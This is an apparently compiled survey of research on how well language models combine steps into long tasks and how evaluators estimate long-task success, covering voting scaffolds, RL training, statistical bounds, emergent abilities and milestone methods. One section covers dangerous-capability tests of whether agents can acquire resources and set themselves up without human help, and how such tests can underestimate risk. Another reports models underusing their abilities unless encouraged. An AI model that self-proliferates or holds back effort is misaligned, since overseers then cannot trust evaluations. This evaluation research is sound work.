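For o4-mini at n = 13, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting and 460,000 for single calls. It also doesn't let the model undo a move. LEAD reduces the chance of accepting a mistake, but if the first answers all agree on a wrong move, the scaffold accepts it without looking ahead. This happened often enough with GPT-5.2 at n = 17 that the researchers had to use 70 initial votes instead of 17.

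Voting also requires a task with separate steps and answers that a program can compare. A move in either puzzle has an exact notation, so two identical answers count as two votes. Two correct drafts of a paragraph or versions of a computer program may not share a single line. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a language model to judge whether answers are equivalent, but its mistakes would affect the vote. Deciding how to split a task is harder still, since several plans may all be good.

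### Training on joined tasks

Developers can also try to improve the model itself, but training it on each skill separately doesn't seem to be enough. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct tasks with data structures, which are ways of organising information in a program. They trained one version of the model on single operations, such as inserting a number at a given position in a list. They trained another on series of operations, for which it had to give only the final state. Both versions had the same number of reinforcement learning steps, with a reward for a correct final answer.

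Training on single operations usually made the model better at those operations but did little for the series, while training on the series improved both. The difference between the two kinds of training was small when a task repeated one operation, larger when insertions and deletions alternated, and largest when the model had to combine the results of separate branches. The extra practice that a series gives per example does not seem to explain its advantage, because in the branching task every version of the model was already close to perfect on the single operations, and only training on the whole task made a substantial difference. Even the version trained on the whole task got much worse as the problems grew.

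He and colleagues also prove a limit on what single-step accuracy can guarantee. If ε is the error rate on single operations, the chance of failing the whole task is at most C × ε, where C measures how much more often, in the worst case, a situation comes up during whole tasks than in the single-operation training. For a task of T steps that the model has some chance of completing, C is at least T. With 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the best possible guarantee is a failure rate of at most 20%. If some situation is ten times rarer in training than in the whole tasks, the bound rises to 200% and guarantees nothing, though the model may still do well.

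The gains from training on whole tasks carried over to binary search trees with unfamiliar shapes, which use the same operations. The gains were modest when a task needed a skill the training didn't cover, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a formal problem. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar difference in programming, where trained models could combine practised skills in new programs but still solved almost none of the problems that needed a qualitatively different solution. In mathematics, however, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two skills separately rarely solved problems that required both.

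Other experiments found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with functions that transform strings of letters. For example, a model that can reverse a string (f) and shift each letter one place along the alphabet (g) still has to learn to apply f to the result of g. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model can learn this as a new skill during reinforcement learning, contrary to the view that such training only strengthens existing abilities.

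*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Its models solved chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. The models had the individual skills, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if the earlier supervised training had included some two-part chains.

The two results may differ because reinforcement learning needs correct attempts to reward, so it can only help a model that already solves some joined problems by itself. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this explanation with chains of four string functions. Without supervised practice on compositions, reinforcement learning left accuracy below 3%. Supervised practice raised accuracy to between 40% and 48%, depending on the functions, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61%. Most of the improvement came from the supervised practice.

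A model that learns to join two problems may also manage three. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on joined pairs of problems instead of single ones raised accuracy on joined triples from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. Yu and colleagues saw weaker transfer to longer questions about dates. A problem's structure matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora trained models to reach a target number by combining given numbers. The models learned to handle larger sets and new arrangements, but they mastered calculations that divide into balanced halves earlier than long, lopsided ones.

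Outside such controlled tasks, skills can be combined in too many ways to train on them all, so developers have to choose. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called STEPS, which labels existing instructions with the skills they need and groups skills that often occur together into a tree. It then picks combinations of skills from different parts of the tree that are still close enough to make sense together, and a language model writes new examples that require them.

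Training on 4,000 such examples raised the untuned version of Llama 3 8B from −25.7 to 23.0 on WildBench, a test of complex instructions. The same number of examples with randomly combined skills raised it to 19.7. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little. Llama rose from 34.2 to 36.3, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral each gained less than half a point. The large gain for untuned Llama may therefore come mainly from learning to follow instructions at all. WildBench also doesn't test the skills separately, so we can't tell from these scores whether the compositionality gap narrowed.

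### What the remedies mean for measurement

With the same weights, o4-mini solved 0%, 16% or 56% of the Checkers Jumping puzzles at n = 12, depending on the scaffold. It ran at a low reasoning setting, and more reasoning might have changed all three figures. The size of a gap therefore depends on the prompt, the scaffold, and the budget of tokens and attempts. A tester who reports a gap should also state who split the task into steps, since supplying the sub-questions or the strategy removes part of the work.

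The model also needs the same number of attempts per step when its steps are tested separately as when it does the whole task. If a tester measures the steps of the model with a 1% step error using single attempts, but lets it vote three times per step on the whole task, the independence baseline predicts 0.004% and the system scores 74%. The model would seem to do far better than its parts allow, but only because of the extra attempts. Measuring the steps with three votes as well would raise the baseline to 74% and remove the difference.

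## What success on short items shows about long tasks

Evaluators often have scores on short items but want to know whether a model can finish a much longer task. Suppose a model answers 300 one-step items without a mistake, and the task takes 100 such steps. The model may still fail the task, because it may make mistakes that are too rare to show up in 300 items. Some tasks may also have more hard steps than others, and a step may be harder in the middle of a task than on its own.

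### What a perfect score guarantees

If a model gets a fraction e of all steps wrong, it answers 300 randomly chosen items correctly with probability (1 − e)³⁰⁰. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible after a perfect score, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − e)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

With 95% confidence, then, the error rate is below about 1%. At that rate, a chain of 100 independent steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05^(100/300), or about 37%. To support a claim of 90% success, a test needs N flawless items, where

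0.05^(100/N) = 0.9, so N = 100 × ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 2,840

| Items answered without a mistake | Highest plausible error rate | Guaranteed success on 100 independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 74% |
| 2,840 | 0.11% | 90% |
| 29,800 | 0.01% | 99% |

These guarantees are lower limits, so the model may be far better. But 300 perfect answers don't rule out a model that fails 63% of its 100-step tasks. A single mistake in the 300 lowers the guaranteed success rate on those tasks from 37% to 21%. The usual standard error formula gives zero for a perfect score, which hides this uncertainty. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this zero doesn't mean the true success rate is exactly 100%.

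Showing that a model will complete the whole task at least 90% of the time takes about 28 flawless short items for every step in the chain. Running the whole task 29 times without a failure would support the same claim, because a model with a 90% success rate would do that just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). For a 100-step task, those runs contain 2,900 steps, almost the same number as the short test. Short items may be easier to write and mark, but they don't reduce the number of steps the model has to get right. Testing whole runs also avoids assuming that errors are independent and that steps are equally hard inside and outside the task.

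### The same average from different tasks

Even if the tester knew that step accuracy was exactly 99% on average, this wouldn't determine how many long tasks the model completes. Imagine that half of all tasks consist of steps the model always gets right, and the other half of steps it gets right 98% of the time. Average success on 100-step tasks is then

(1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰) / 2 = 57%

This is much higher than the 36.6% that the mean of 99% implies. If each task instead contains 50 easy steps and 50 hard ones, the success rate is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36.4%, slightly below 36.6%.

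| Where the hard steps are | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps equally hard (99%) | 90% | 36.6% | 0.7% |
| All in half of the tasks | 91% | 56.6% | 50% |
| Half of the steps in every task | 90% | 36.4% | 0.6% |

The success rate is higher when the hard steps are concentrated in some tasks than when every task contains some and could fail. Many mistakes then occur in runs that an earlier mistake has already spoiled, and the tasks without hard steps always succeed.

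At the extremes, a model with 99% step accuracy could complete none of its tasks or 99% of them. It completes none if every task contains one step that it always gets wrong and 99 that it always gets right. If it instead gets every step wrong in 1% of tasks and makes no mistakes in the rest, it completes 99%. GPT-5.2's failures on Checkers Jumping came close to the first case, since a few positions caused most of them.

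In all of these cases, a randomly chosen step goes wrong 1% of the time, so an average step score can't be used to distinguish them. Testing two steps from the same task hardly helps with the first example. The model gets both right 98.02% of the time if the hard steps are concentrated in half of the tasks and 98.01% of the time if all steps are equally hard, a difference that would take millions of pairs to detect.

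To distinguish the cases, the tester needs to know which steps are hard and which tasks include them. Finding the hard steps takes many repeats, since even 148 correct answers in a row on a step wouldn't show with 95% confidence that the model's accuracy on it is above 98%. Long runs show the difference more directly, because by 500 steps the predictions in the table range from under 1% to 50%.

The share of tasks that fail can't exceed the average number of mistakes per task, however the mistakes are spread, because every failed task contains at least one. An error rate of 0.1% per step is therefore low enough to keep failures on 100-step tasks to at most 10%. Establishing this limit would take about 3,000 flawless items, only slightly more than the 2,840 needed if errors are independent. With 300 flawless items, though, dropping the assumption of independence lowers the guaranteed success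 rate from 37% to under 1%. Both calculations assume that the items are a random sample of the steps in the tasks and that the steps are no harder in context.

### What repeated attempts can show

Milletarì and Kundu's framework, published in November 2026, uses repeated attempts to measure how much success varies between tasks. It sorts results into three levels. A scenario is a set of tools and a starting state, such as a simulated bank's support desk. An instance is one task in that scenario, and a sample is one attempt, which either succeeds or fails. If an agent succeeds in C of its N attempts at a task, C/N estimates its chance of success on that task. The average of C/N over many tasks estimates its chance of success on a new task of the same kind.

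The uncertainty of that average has two sources. For M tasks with N attempts each, its variance is

τ²/M + q/(NM)

Here τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks, and q measures how unpredictable the result of a single attempt is. Adding tasks reduces both terms, but adding attempts per task reduces only the second.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with a simulation of 20 tasks, whose success rates they drew at random between 0% and 100%. After 20 attempts at each task, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 different tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the correct value. In this model, even an unlimited number of attempts at 20 tasks would typically leave an error of about 6.5 points.

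The earlier calculation needs 300 different items. Repeating 30 items ten times each also produces 300 results, but if the model either always or never succeeds at a given step, the repeats add no information. In that case, a perfect score rules out only error rates above about 10%.

Repeated attempts can also show how consistently an agent succeeds. The framework estimates pass^k, the chance that k separate attempts at the same task all succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts. Of the 252 ways to choose five of those attempts, 56 include only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is 22%. Raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, but that method overestimates pass^5 on average.

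An average over tasks causes a larger error, in the opposite direction. In one of Milletarì and Kundu's examples, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, for an average of 35%. Taking 0.35 to the fifth power predicts five successes in a row on 0.5% of tasks. The correct calculation takes the fifth power for each kind of task before averaging:

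0.75 × 0.2⁵ + 0.25 × 0.8⁵ = 8.2%

The same effect raised success from 37% to 57% in the 100-step example. But k counts repeats of one task, not different steps within a task, so pass^k predicts how an agent will do on a longer task only if that task repeats the same short one under unchanged conditions.

The method requires the result of every attempt, labelled by task, with at least k independent attempts per task. Published benchmark averages usually don't include this. Milletarì and Kundu also point out that extra attempts can't correct for test tasks that don't represent the ones the agent will face in use.

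The paper applies the framework to two versions of Qwen-3.8-27b on Thinkingbox, a benchmark with 507 tasks in five simulated business settings. Further reinforcement learning raised the average success rate in every setting. In banking support, it rose from 47.9% to 62.4%. But of the 104 banking tasks, the model improved on 69, got worse on 28 and stayed the same on seven. Of these changes, 46 passed the paper's test for statistical significance. About five would probably pass by chance, so most of the 46 are likely to be real.

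The two versions differed much less when the agent had several tries and needed only one success. With five tries, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and with 20 it almost disappeared. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mainly made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve some of the time. This consistency helps on long tasks, where the agent may get only one attempt at each step.

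### When the steps share a web page

These calculations don't cover steps that become harder inside a longer task, which STaD's tests and the self-conditioning experiments suggest can happen. Web pages are useful for studying this effect because testers can put several simple tasks on the same page.

Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web*, took tasks such as ticking checkboxes, entering a password and closing a dialog box. They joined between two and eight of them at a time, linking the instructions with phrases such as "and then". The resulting benchmark, CompWoB, has 50 joined tasks. The last column below multiplies each single-task score eight times, which gives the lowest success rate that the independence baseline would predict for any of the joined tasks:

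| Agent | Single tasks | Joined tasks | Product for eight parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents, with prompts | 94.0% | 24.9% | 61% |
| Small models fine-tuned on single tasks | 85.4% | 54.8% | 28% |
| HTML-T5++, fine-tuned on a better mix of single tasks | 95.2% | 61.5% | 67% |

The prompted agents did better than the first group of fine-tuned models on single tasks but much worse on joined ones. Their joined score was far below even the score predicted for eight parts. That comparison is rough because the single-task scores are averages over a wider set of tasks than Furuta and colleagues joined. The prompts also contained examples and advice for single tasks but none for joined ones, so the agents had less help with the joined tasks.

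The order of the instructions mattered too. In some versions, the instructions said to do the later parts "after solving" the first one, so the order in the text no longer matched the order of the actions. Performance fell by 6.9% for prompted agents and 23.8% for fine-tuned ones. The parts hadn't changed, so scores on the separate parts could not have predicted the drop.

These agents relied on models from 2023 or earlier. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) reported results on CompWoB+, a larger version with 100 tasks for each number of components from three to eight. A component might be a table to read, a login form or a list of options. The model sees the whole page and must write all its actions in one response.

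If success depended only on the number of components and the error rate stayed the same, a model that solves a fraction s of tasks with three components should solve s^(8/3) of those with eight. Li and colleagues don't make this prediction. The figures in the third column apply the formula to their scores:

| Model | Three components | Eight, predicted by multiplying | Eight, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
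| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 65% | 19% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 92% | 46% |

Multiplying greatly overestimated both models' scores. The average error rate per component would have to rise from about 5% to 19% for Qwen3-8B, and from 1% to 9% for GPT-4o mini, to produce the measured scores. Random variation in 100 independent tasks couldn't explain a difference this large. Even if Qwen3-8B's true success rate on three components were 76%, near the bottom of its 95% interval, the prediction for eight would be about 48%.

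But the 100 tasks at each size aren't independent. They are ten combinations of components, each in ten versions that differ in details such as the text on a button. By Milletarì and Kundu's reasoning, this gives much less information than 100 different combinations would. All the combinations draw on the same ten kinds of component. If one kind is especially hard, a combination of eight is more likely to include it than a combination of three. With only ten combinations per size, a few unlucky choices could make the larger tasks unusually difficult.

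The test conditions may also have made the larger tasks harder. Qwen3-8B had at most 5,000 tokens for thinking, and a page with more components gives it more to think about. Li and colleagues also tested Qwen3-14B, whose success rate fell by 25.3% between seven and eight components. A steady loss per component wouldn't normally produce such a sharp drop after a good score at seven, so the thinking limit or the particular combinations may be responsible. GPT-4o mini has no separate thinking stage, so a thinking limit can't explain its drop, and its list of actions would probably fit easily within its own 5,000-token limit.

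Li and colleagues recovered most of the loss by having the model split the page into smaller pages with one goal each, try actions on them, and use the successful attempts as examples when it returned to the full page. On pages with eight components, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 19% to 61% and GPT-4o mini's from 46% to 88%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lacked the ability to combine the components, not the knowledge to handle them.

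Both improved scores are within four points of the predictions in the table, but the match means little. The method also ran the model's actions in a simulator, allowed up to three attempts at each part and told the model which kinds of component to expect. This help would probably also have raised the scores on three components, which would have raised the predictions. To isolate the effect of sharing a page, a tester would have to give the model the same attempts and feedback on the separate components as on the full page.

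Prediction is even harder on real websites, which don't come with a list of components and can have unclear boundaries between parts. The models in this experiment are also small by the standards of 2026. Qwen3-8B solved 12.1% of a subset of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, while OpenAI reports 67.3% for GPT-5.5 on a version with similar tasks but different scoring. CompWoB+ shows that extrapolation from short tasks can fail badly, but we can't infer from it how badly it would fail for GPT-5.5.

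### Steady gains that look like a jump

A model's score on long tasks can also improve much faster than its score on single steps. Suppose each new model in a series makes half as many mistakes per step as the one before:

| Step accuracy | Average mistakes in 100 steps | Tasks completed without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 8 | 0.02% |
| 96% | 4 | 2% |
| 98% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 0.5 | 61% |

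The number of mistakes falls steadily, but an evaluator who scores only whole tasks would see almost no progress between the first two models and then a rapid rise in the success rate. With 50 test tasks, the second model would have about a 43% chance of completing none, even though it makes half as many mistakes as the first.

This effect is central to a debate about "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) collected dozens of tasks that small models seemed unable to do but larger ones could, with performance improving suddenly at some size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, and each token is right with probability p, the score is roughly pᴸ, which can rise suddenly while p improves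 smoothly. They acknowledge that errors in different tokens aren't really independent, but found that the approximation produced curves like the published ones.

They tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. Performance on longer answers seemed to jump at the largest model size when answers had to match exactly, but it improved smoothly with size when they scored the same answers by how many tokens needed correcting. With larger test sets, they also found that small models that had seemed to score zero sometimes answered correctly. As answers got longer, the exact-match score fell by a roughly constant factor per token, as pᴸ predicts.

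Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of these abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When they switched to the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to each option, the jumps they examined in the multiple-choice results of Google's LaMDA models disappeared.

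The 2022 paper had already noted that exact matching could make gradual gains look sudden, but considered this an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occurred in tasks where the model only had to choose a category. Later experiments support that doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models throughout pre-training on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval. Performance began to improve once the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This threshold remained when the paper replaced accuracy with the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer.

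*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found something similar in models that differed only in their random seed. On additions longer than those in their training data, the models fell into separate clusters instead of spreading evenly from poor to good. The clusters remained when the paper replaced exact matching with a continuous measure based on each answer's worst token, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be their only cause.

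The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across BIG-Bench. By this formula, four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not count as an example of emergence, although the last improvement looks abrupt. However, Schaeffer and colleagues also used hand-labelled examples, and the 92% figure comes from those. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) concludes that the choice of scoring explains some reported jumps but not all.

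A sudden improvement on long tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a new way to combine steps. In the table above, only the error rate changes. An evaluator can check by also scoring the individual steps in the same runs. If step accuracy rises smoothly and pⁿ reproduces the whole-task scores, step accuracy is enough to explain the jump. If whole-task success rises much more than expected from the step scores, the model may have become better at combining steps or recovering from mistakes, or its mistakes may have become concentrated in fewer tasks.

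A score near zero on long tasks also doesn't mean progress will be slow. In this example, halving the error rate three more times raises the share of tasks the model completes from 2% to 61%.

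## Predicting a whole task from its milestones

When an agent almost never finishes a long task, a tester can run the whole task a hundred times without seeing a single success. Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a milestone method for such tasks in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), which includes tests of whether an agent could acquire resources and set itself up without human help. The method divides a task into ordered stages. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, the agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. The tester starts the agent at each stage, with the earlier stages already completed for it, and records how often it passes.

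Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the estimate in a simplified form as

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

where P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that the agent passes the second milestone once it has passed the first. The independence baseline also multiplies success rates, but the tester measures those rates on separate parts. The milestone formula is exact if every successful run passes all the milestones in order and the prepared states match the ones the agent reaches by itself.

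Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so it completes one run in 1,000. In 100 full runs, the tester has a 90% chance of seeing no successes. If the tester instead does 100 runs at each milestone, they see about ten successes at each and can multiply the three rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. The typical error of the estimate falls from 0.32 to 0.05 percentage points. This comparison is slightly unfair to full runs, because most of them fail at the first milestone and could stop there. But even if the tester used the effort saved to do more full runs, about 270 in all, the typical error would still be 0.19 points.

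Højmark and colleagues prove that milestones never make the estimate noisier, as long as the formula's assumptions hold. With N full runs, the variance is p(1 − p)/N, where p is the chance of completing the task. With N runs at each milestone, it is about p² × Σ(1/pᵢ − 1)/N, where pᵢ is the chance of passing milestone i. (The second expression leaves out some small terms, but the result also holds with them.)

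### Comparing the estimate with full runs

To test whether the estimates are also correct, Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks that agents could complete often enough for successes to be counted. The tasks had two to eight milestones each and involved working in a terminal, running Python code, and solving logic and mathematics problems. They chose tasks in which each stage depends on the result of the one before, which should suit the method. They used GPT-4o for six tasks and GPT-3.5 for the four easier ones, with 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone.

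The agent had to submit an answer at every milestone, and the researchers graded the full runs in two ways. The strict grade required every intermediate answer to be correct and in the right order, as the milestone method assumes. The other grade depended only on the final answer, which is usually all that matters in practice.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Full runs, strict grading | Full runs, final answer only |
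|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it and change it again | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Fix a script and use its output in a calculation | 36% | 45% | 30% | 40% |
| Work out how long a marathon runner would take to reach the Moon | 18% | 23% | 20% | 25% |
| Write a script for a number sequence and two more that use its output | 67% | 75% | 72% | 76% |
| Deduce who gave no present at a gift exchange | 32% | 40% | 38% | 48% |
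| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 39% | 48% | 46% | 79% |
| Analyse a file of food sales | 77% | 84% | 73% | 95% |
| Calculate a Fibonacci number and use it twice | 25% | 33% | 27% | 29% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 65% | 58% | 91% |
| Keep doubling a number | 95% | 97% | 96% | 96% |

The estimates fit the results under strict grading well. The average predicted success rate over the ten tasks was 44%, and the agents achieved 46%. Only the first task's result fell outside its interval, because of one success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, about a quarter of such experiments would still have at least one success.

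When only the final answer counted, the average success rate was 58%. The estimate was too low for every task, and for seven of them the measured rate was above the upper limit. For two of those seven, the difference was less than two points, which is within the error of about four points for a rate of 25% or 76% measured over 100 runs. But in the folder and freon tasks, the rate was more than 25 points above the limit.

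Both gradings use the same full runs, so the difference between them shows which successes were missed. In 33 of the 100 runs of the folder task, the agent gave the right final answer without submitting every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The milestone method estimates the chance of completing the task by one particular route, but an agent may succeed by another. Højmark and colleagues expect the error to be larger for more complex tasks. For instance, a programmer could fix several faults in a large program in any order, but a fixed sequence of milestones would count only one of those orders.

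Phuong and colleagues also had a method for agents that can't get past a milestone. At each step, the model produces several possible actions, which the tester ranks from most to least probable. A human expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. If this is number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even the top choice therefore halves the estimate, however easy the step. Højmark and colleagues got an estimate of 0.4% for the task of doubling a number, although the agent succeeded in 96% of full runs. Eight top choices in a row would give that estimate, since (1/2)⁸ is about 0.4%.

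### Why the estimate can be too low or too high

Other routes are one of several reasons why a milestone estimate may be wrong. Imagine a task with two stages, each of which the agent passes 50% of the time when started from a prepared state. The estimate is 25%, but the true success rate depends on what happens in a full run:

| In a full run | Estimate | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing differs from the test | 25% | 25% |
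| A fifth of the runs that fail the first stage finish by another route | 25% | 35% |
| The agent gets two tries at each stage instead of one | 25% | 56% |
| Notes from the first stage raise its success rate in the second to 60% | 25% | 30% |
| Half of its first-stage results are too messy to continue from | 25% | 12.5% |

Retries make the largest difference in this example. A test that stops at the first wrong answer does not count recoveries. The effect grows with the number of stages. With four stages, the estimate from one try at each would be 6%, while the true rate with two tries at each would be 32%.

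The last two rows depend on who did the earlier work. Phuong and colleagues started later stages from a solution written by a person. Such a solution may be tidier than anything the agent would produce, but the agent starts without its own notes or any memory of what it has tried. Højmark and colleagues picked a random run that had passed the previous milestone and let the agent continue from that run's full text, with the same number of messages left. This keeps the agent's own context, including its flaws.

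This choice made a large difference on the first task in their table. GPT-3.5 passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 runs, and its work in those seven was poor. When it continued from that work, its estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1%. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%. GPT-3.5 must have passed the second milestone more than half the time from the human solution and almost never from its own. The true rate was probably between the two estimates, since full runs succeeded 1% of the time under strict grading and 3% when only the final answer counted.

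That example also shows a weakness of starting from the agent's own work. The 100 tests of the second milestone started from only seven different texts. As with repeated attempts at the same few tasks, treating these tests as independent makes the interval too narrow. The problem is worst on hard tasks, where testers most need the method.

Whether an error is harmful depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to use an agent for office work may be disappointed by an overestimate. If the task is dangerous, an underestimate is worse because it can make the agent seem safer than it is.

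### What ten failures at every milestone show

If the agent never passes one of the milestones, multiplying the observed rates gives zero. To avoid this, Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian estimate that initially treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After ten failures in ten runs, the expected rate is 1 in 12. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten runs at each of four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit below 1 in 2,700 for the chance that one complete run succeeds.

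An agent in use may make far more than one attempt. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use the same forty failures to limit the risk over a long series of attempts, and find that the length of the series depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, the forty failures are enough to conclude with 97.5% confidence that the risk of completing the task is at most 1% over up to 169 attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, the same conclusion holds for only 10 attempts.

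To see where these numbers come from, suppose the agent's true chance of passing is p at every milestone. It fails all forty tests with probability (1 − p)⁴⁰. Setting this to 2.5% gives the highest chance that the record leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) = 8.8%

If every failure restarts the task, the agent needs four successes in a row, which has a probability of p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. In B attempts, the streak could end at the fourth attempt or any later one, which makes B − 3 possibilities. The risk is therefore at most (B − 3) × p⁴, which stays below 1% up to B = 169. This bound is slightly too high, because a new streak can only begin after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues extend the limit to 185 attempts with a more exact calculation by computer.

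If the agent keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures in between. The chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven. These are the risks for an agent whose success rate is 8.8% at every milestone:

| Attempts | Every failure restarts the task | The agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 0.3% | 65% |
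| 100 | 0.5% | 98% |
| 169 | 0.9% | over 99.9% |

The table shows how capable an agent could be and still have a reasonable chance of failing all forty tests. It doesn't estimate what Gemini 1.0 would have done. After 169 attempts, an agent that capable would almost certainly have completed the task if it kept its progress, but would almost certainly have failed if it had to restart.

Most real tasks are somewhere between these extremes, with a few checkpoints that save progress. Each checkpoint makes the task easier for the agent but harder to test. To limit the risk to 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, a tester would need about 1,200 failures and no successes if every mistake restarts the task, but about 16 million if progress is never lost. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that, when success is rare, the most efficient plan is to spread tests evenly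 over the milestones in the stretches that the agent will probably not complete. Stretches that it will almost certainly complete eventually need very few tests.

All these limits depend on what the paper calls the transport assumption, which is that the agent's chance of passing a milestone in deployment is never higher than its chance from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. The forty tests can't check this. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if its own notes make the next stage easier. The model also doesn't account for an agent that skips a milestone or finds another route, as the agents in Højmark and colleagues' experiment often seem to have done.

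The assumption can fail even if the prepared states look right. Suppose that in some deployments a single lucky circumstance, such as a badly protected server, lets the agent pass every milestone, and that it passes none in the others. If each test is a fresh start, forty failures show only that this circumstance occurs less than 8.8% of the time. The agent's chance of completing the task in just four attempts could then be almost 8.8%, not the 1 in 16,600 that multiplying gives. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar example with two milestones to show that limiting the average success rate isn't enough.

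### Doing worse than the parts predict

The agents in Højmark and colleagues' tasks did better than the milestone estimates. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) predicted a model's results from subtasks it did in isolation, and found that it did worse than predicted.

In one of the tasks, a model has to build the tallest tower it can using two blocks from a set of three to five. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, but the model isn't given their heights. It can measure any block as often as it likes, with a typical random error of 10% per reading. Averaging four readings halves that error.

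Everitt and colleagues first asked each model simply to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated how well it should do on the tower. The simulation added errors from this record to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average over 10,000 simulations is the result to expect if the model measures blocks as well during the full task as it does when that is its only job. They compare this prediction with the model's actual result and with a random choice of blocks:

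GD = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

The score is 0.75 if random towers average 15 cm, the prediction is 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. A score of 1 means the model did as well as predicted from its subtask results.

They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025. The other tasks were to divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, to build such towers despite random disruptions, and to do all of this when the heights were unknown. Most models scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block in the larger tasks than when it only had to estimate a height. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but went ahead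 with the ones it had.

GD stands for goal-directedness, which Everitt and colleagues define as a model's tendency to use its abilities and resources to reach a given goal. They interpret a low score as a failure to use an ability, but a failure to combine the parts would also lower the score, because it measures the difference between the performance predicted from the parts and the model's actual performance. A model might measure one block well when that is its only task, yet be unable to keep track of how uncertain each height is while also planning a tower.

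Three checks support the researchers' interpretation. The models' written reasoning nearly always contained the right plan, although in three of the four tasks the researchers had to hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Encouragement contains no information about how to measure blocks, so at least part of the shortfall can't come from missing ability. But the encouraged model still did much worse than predicted.

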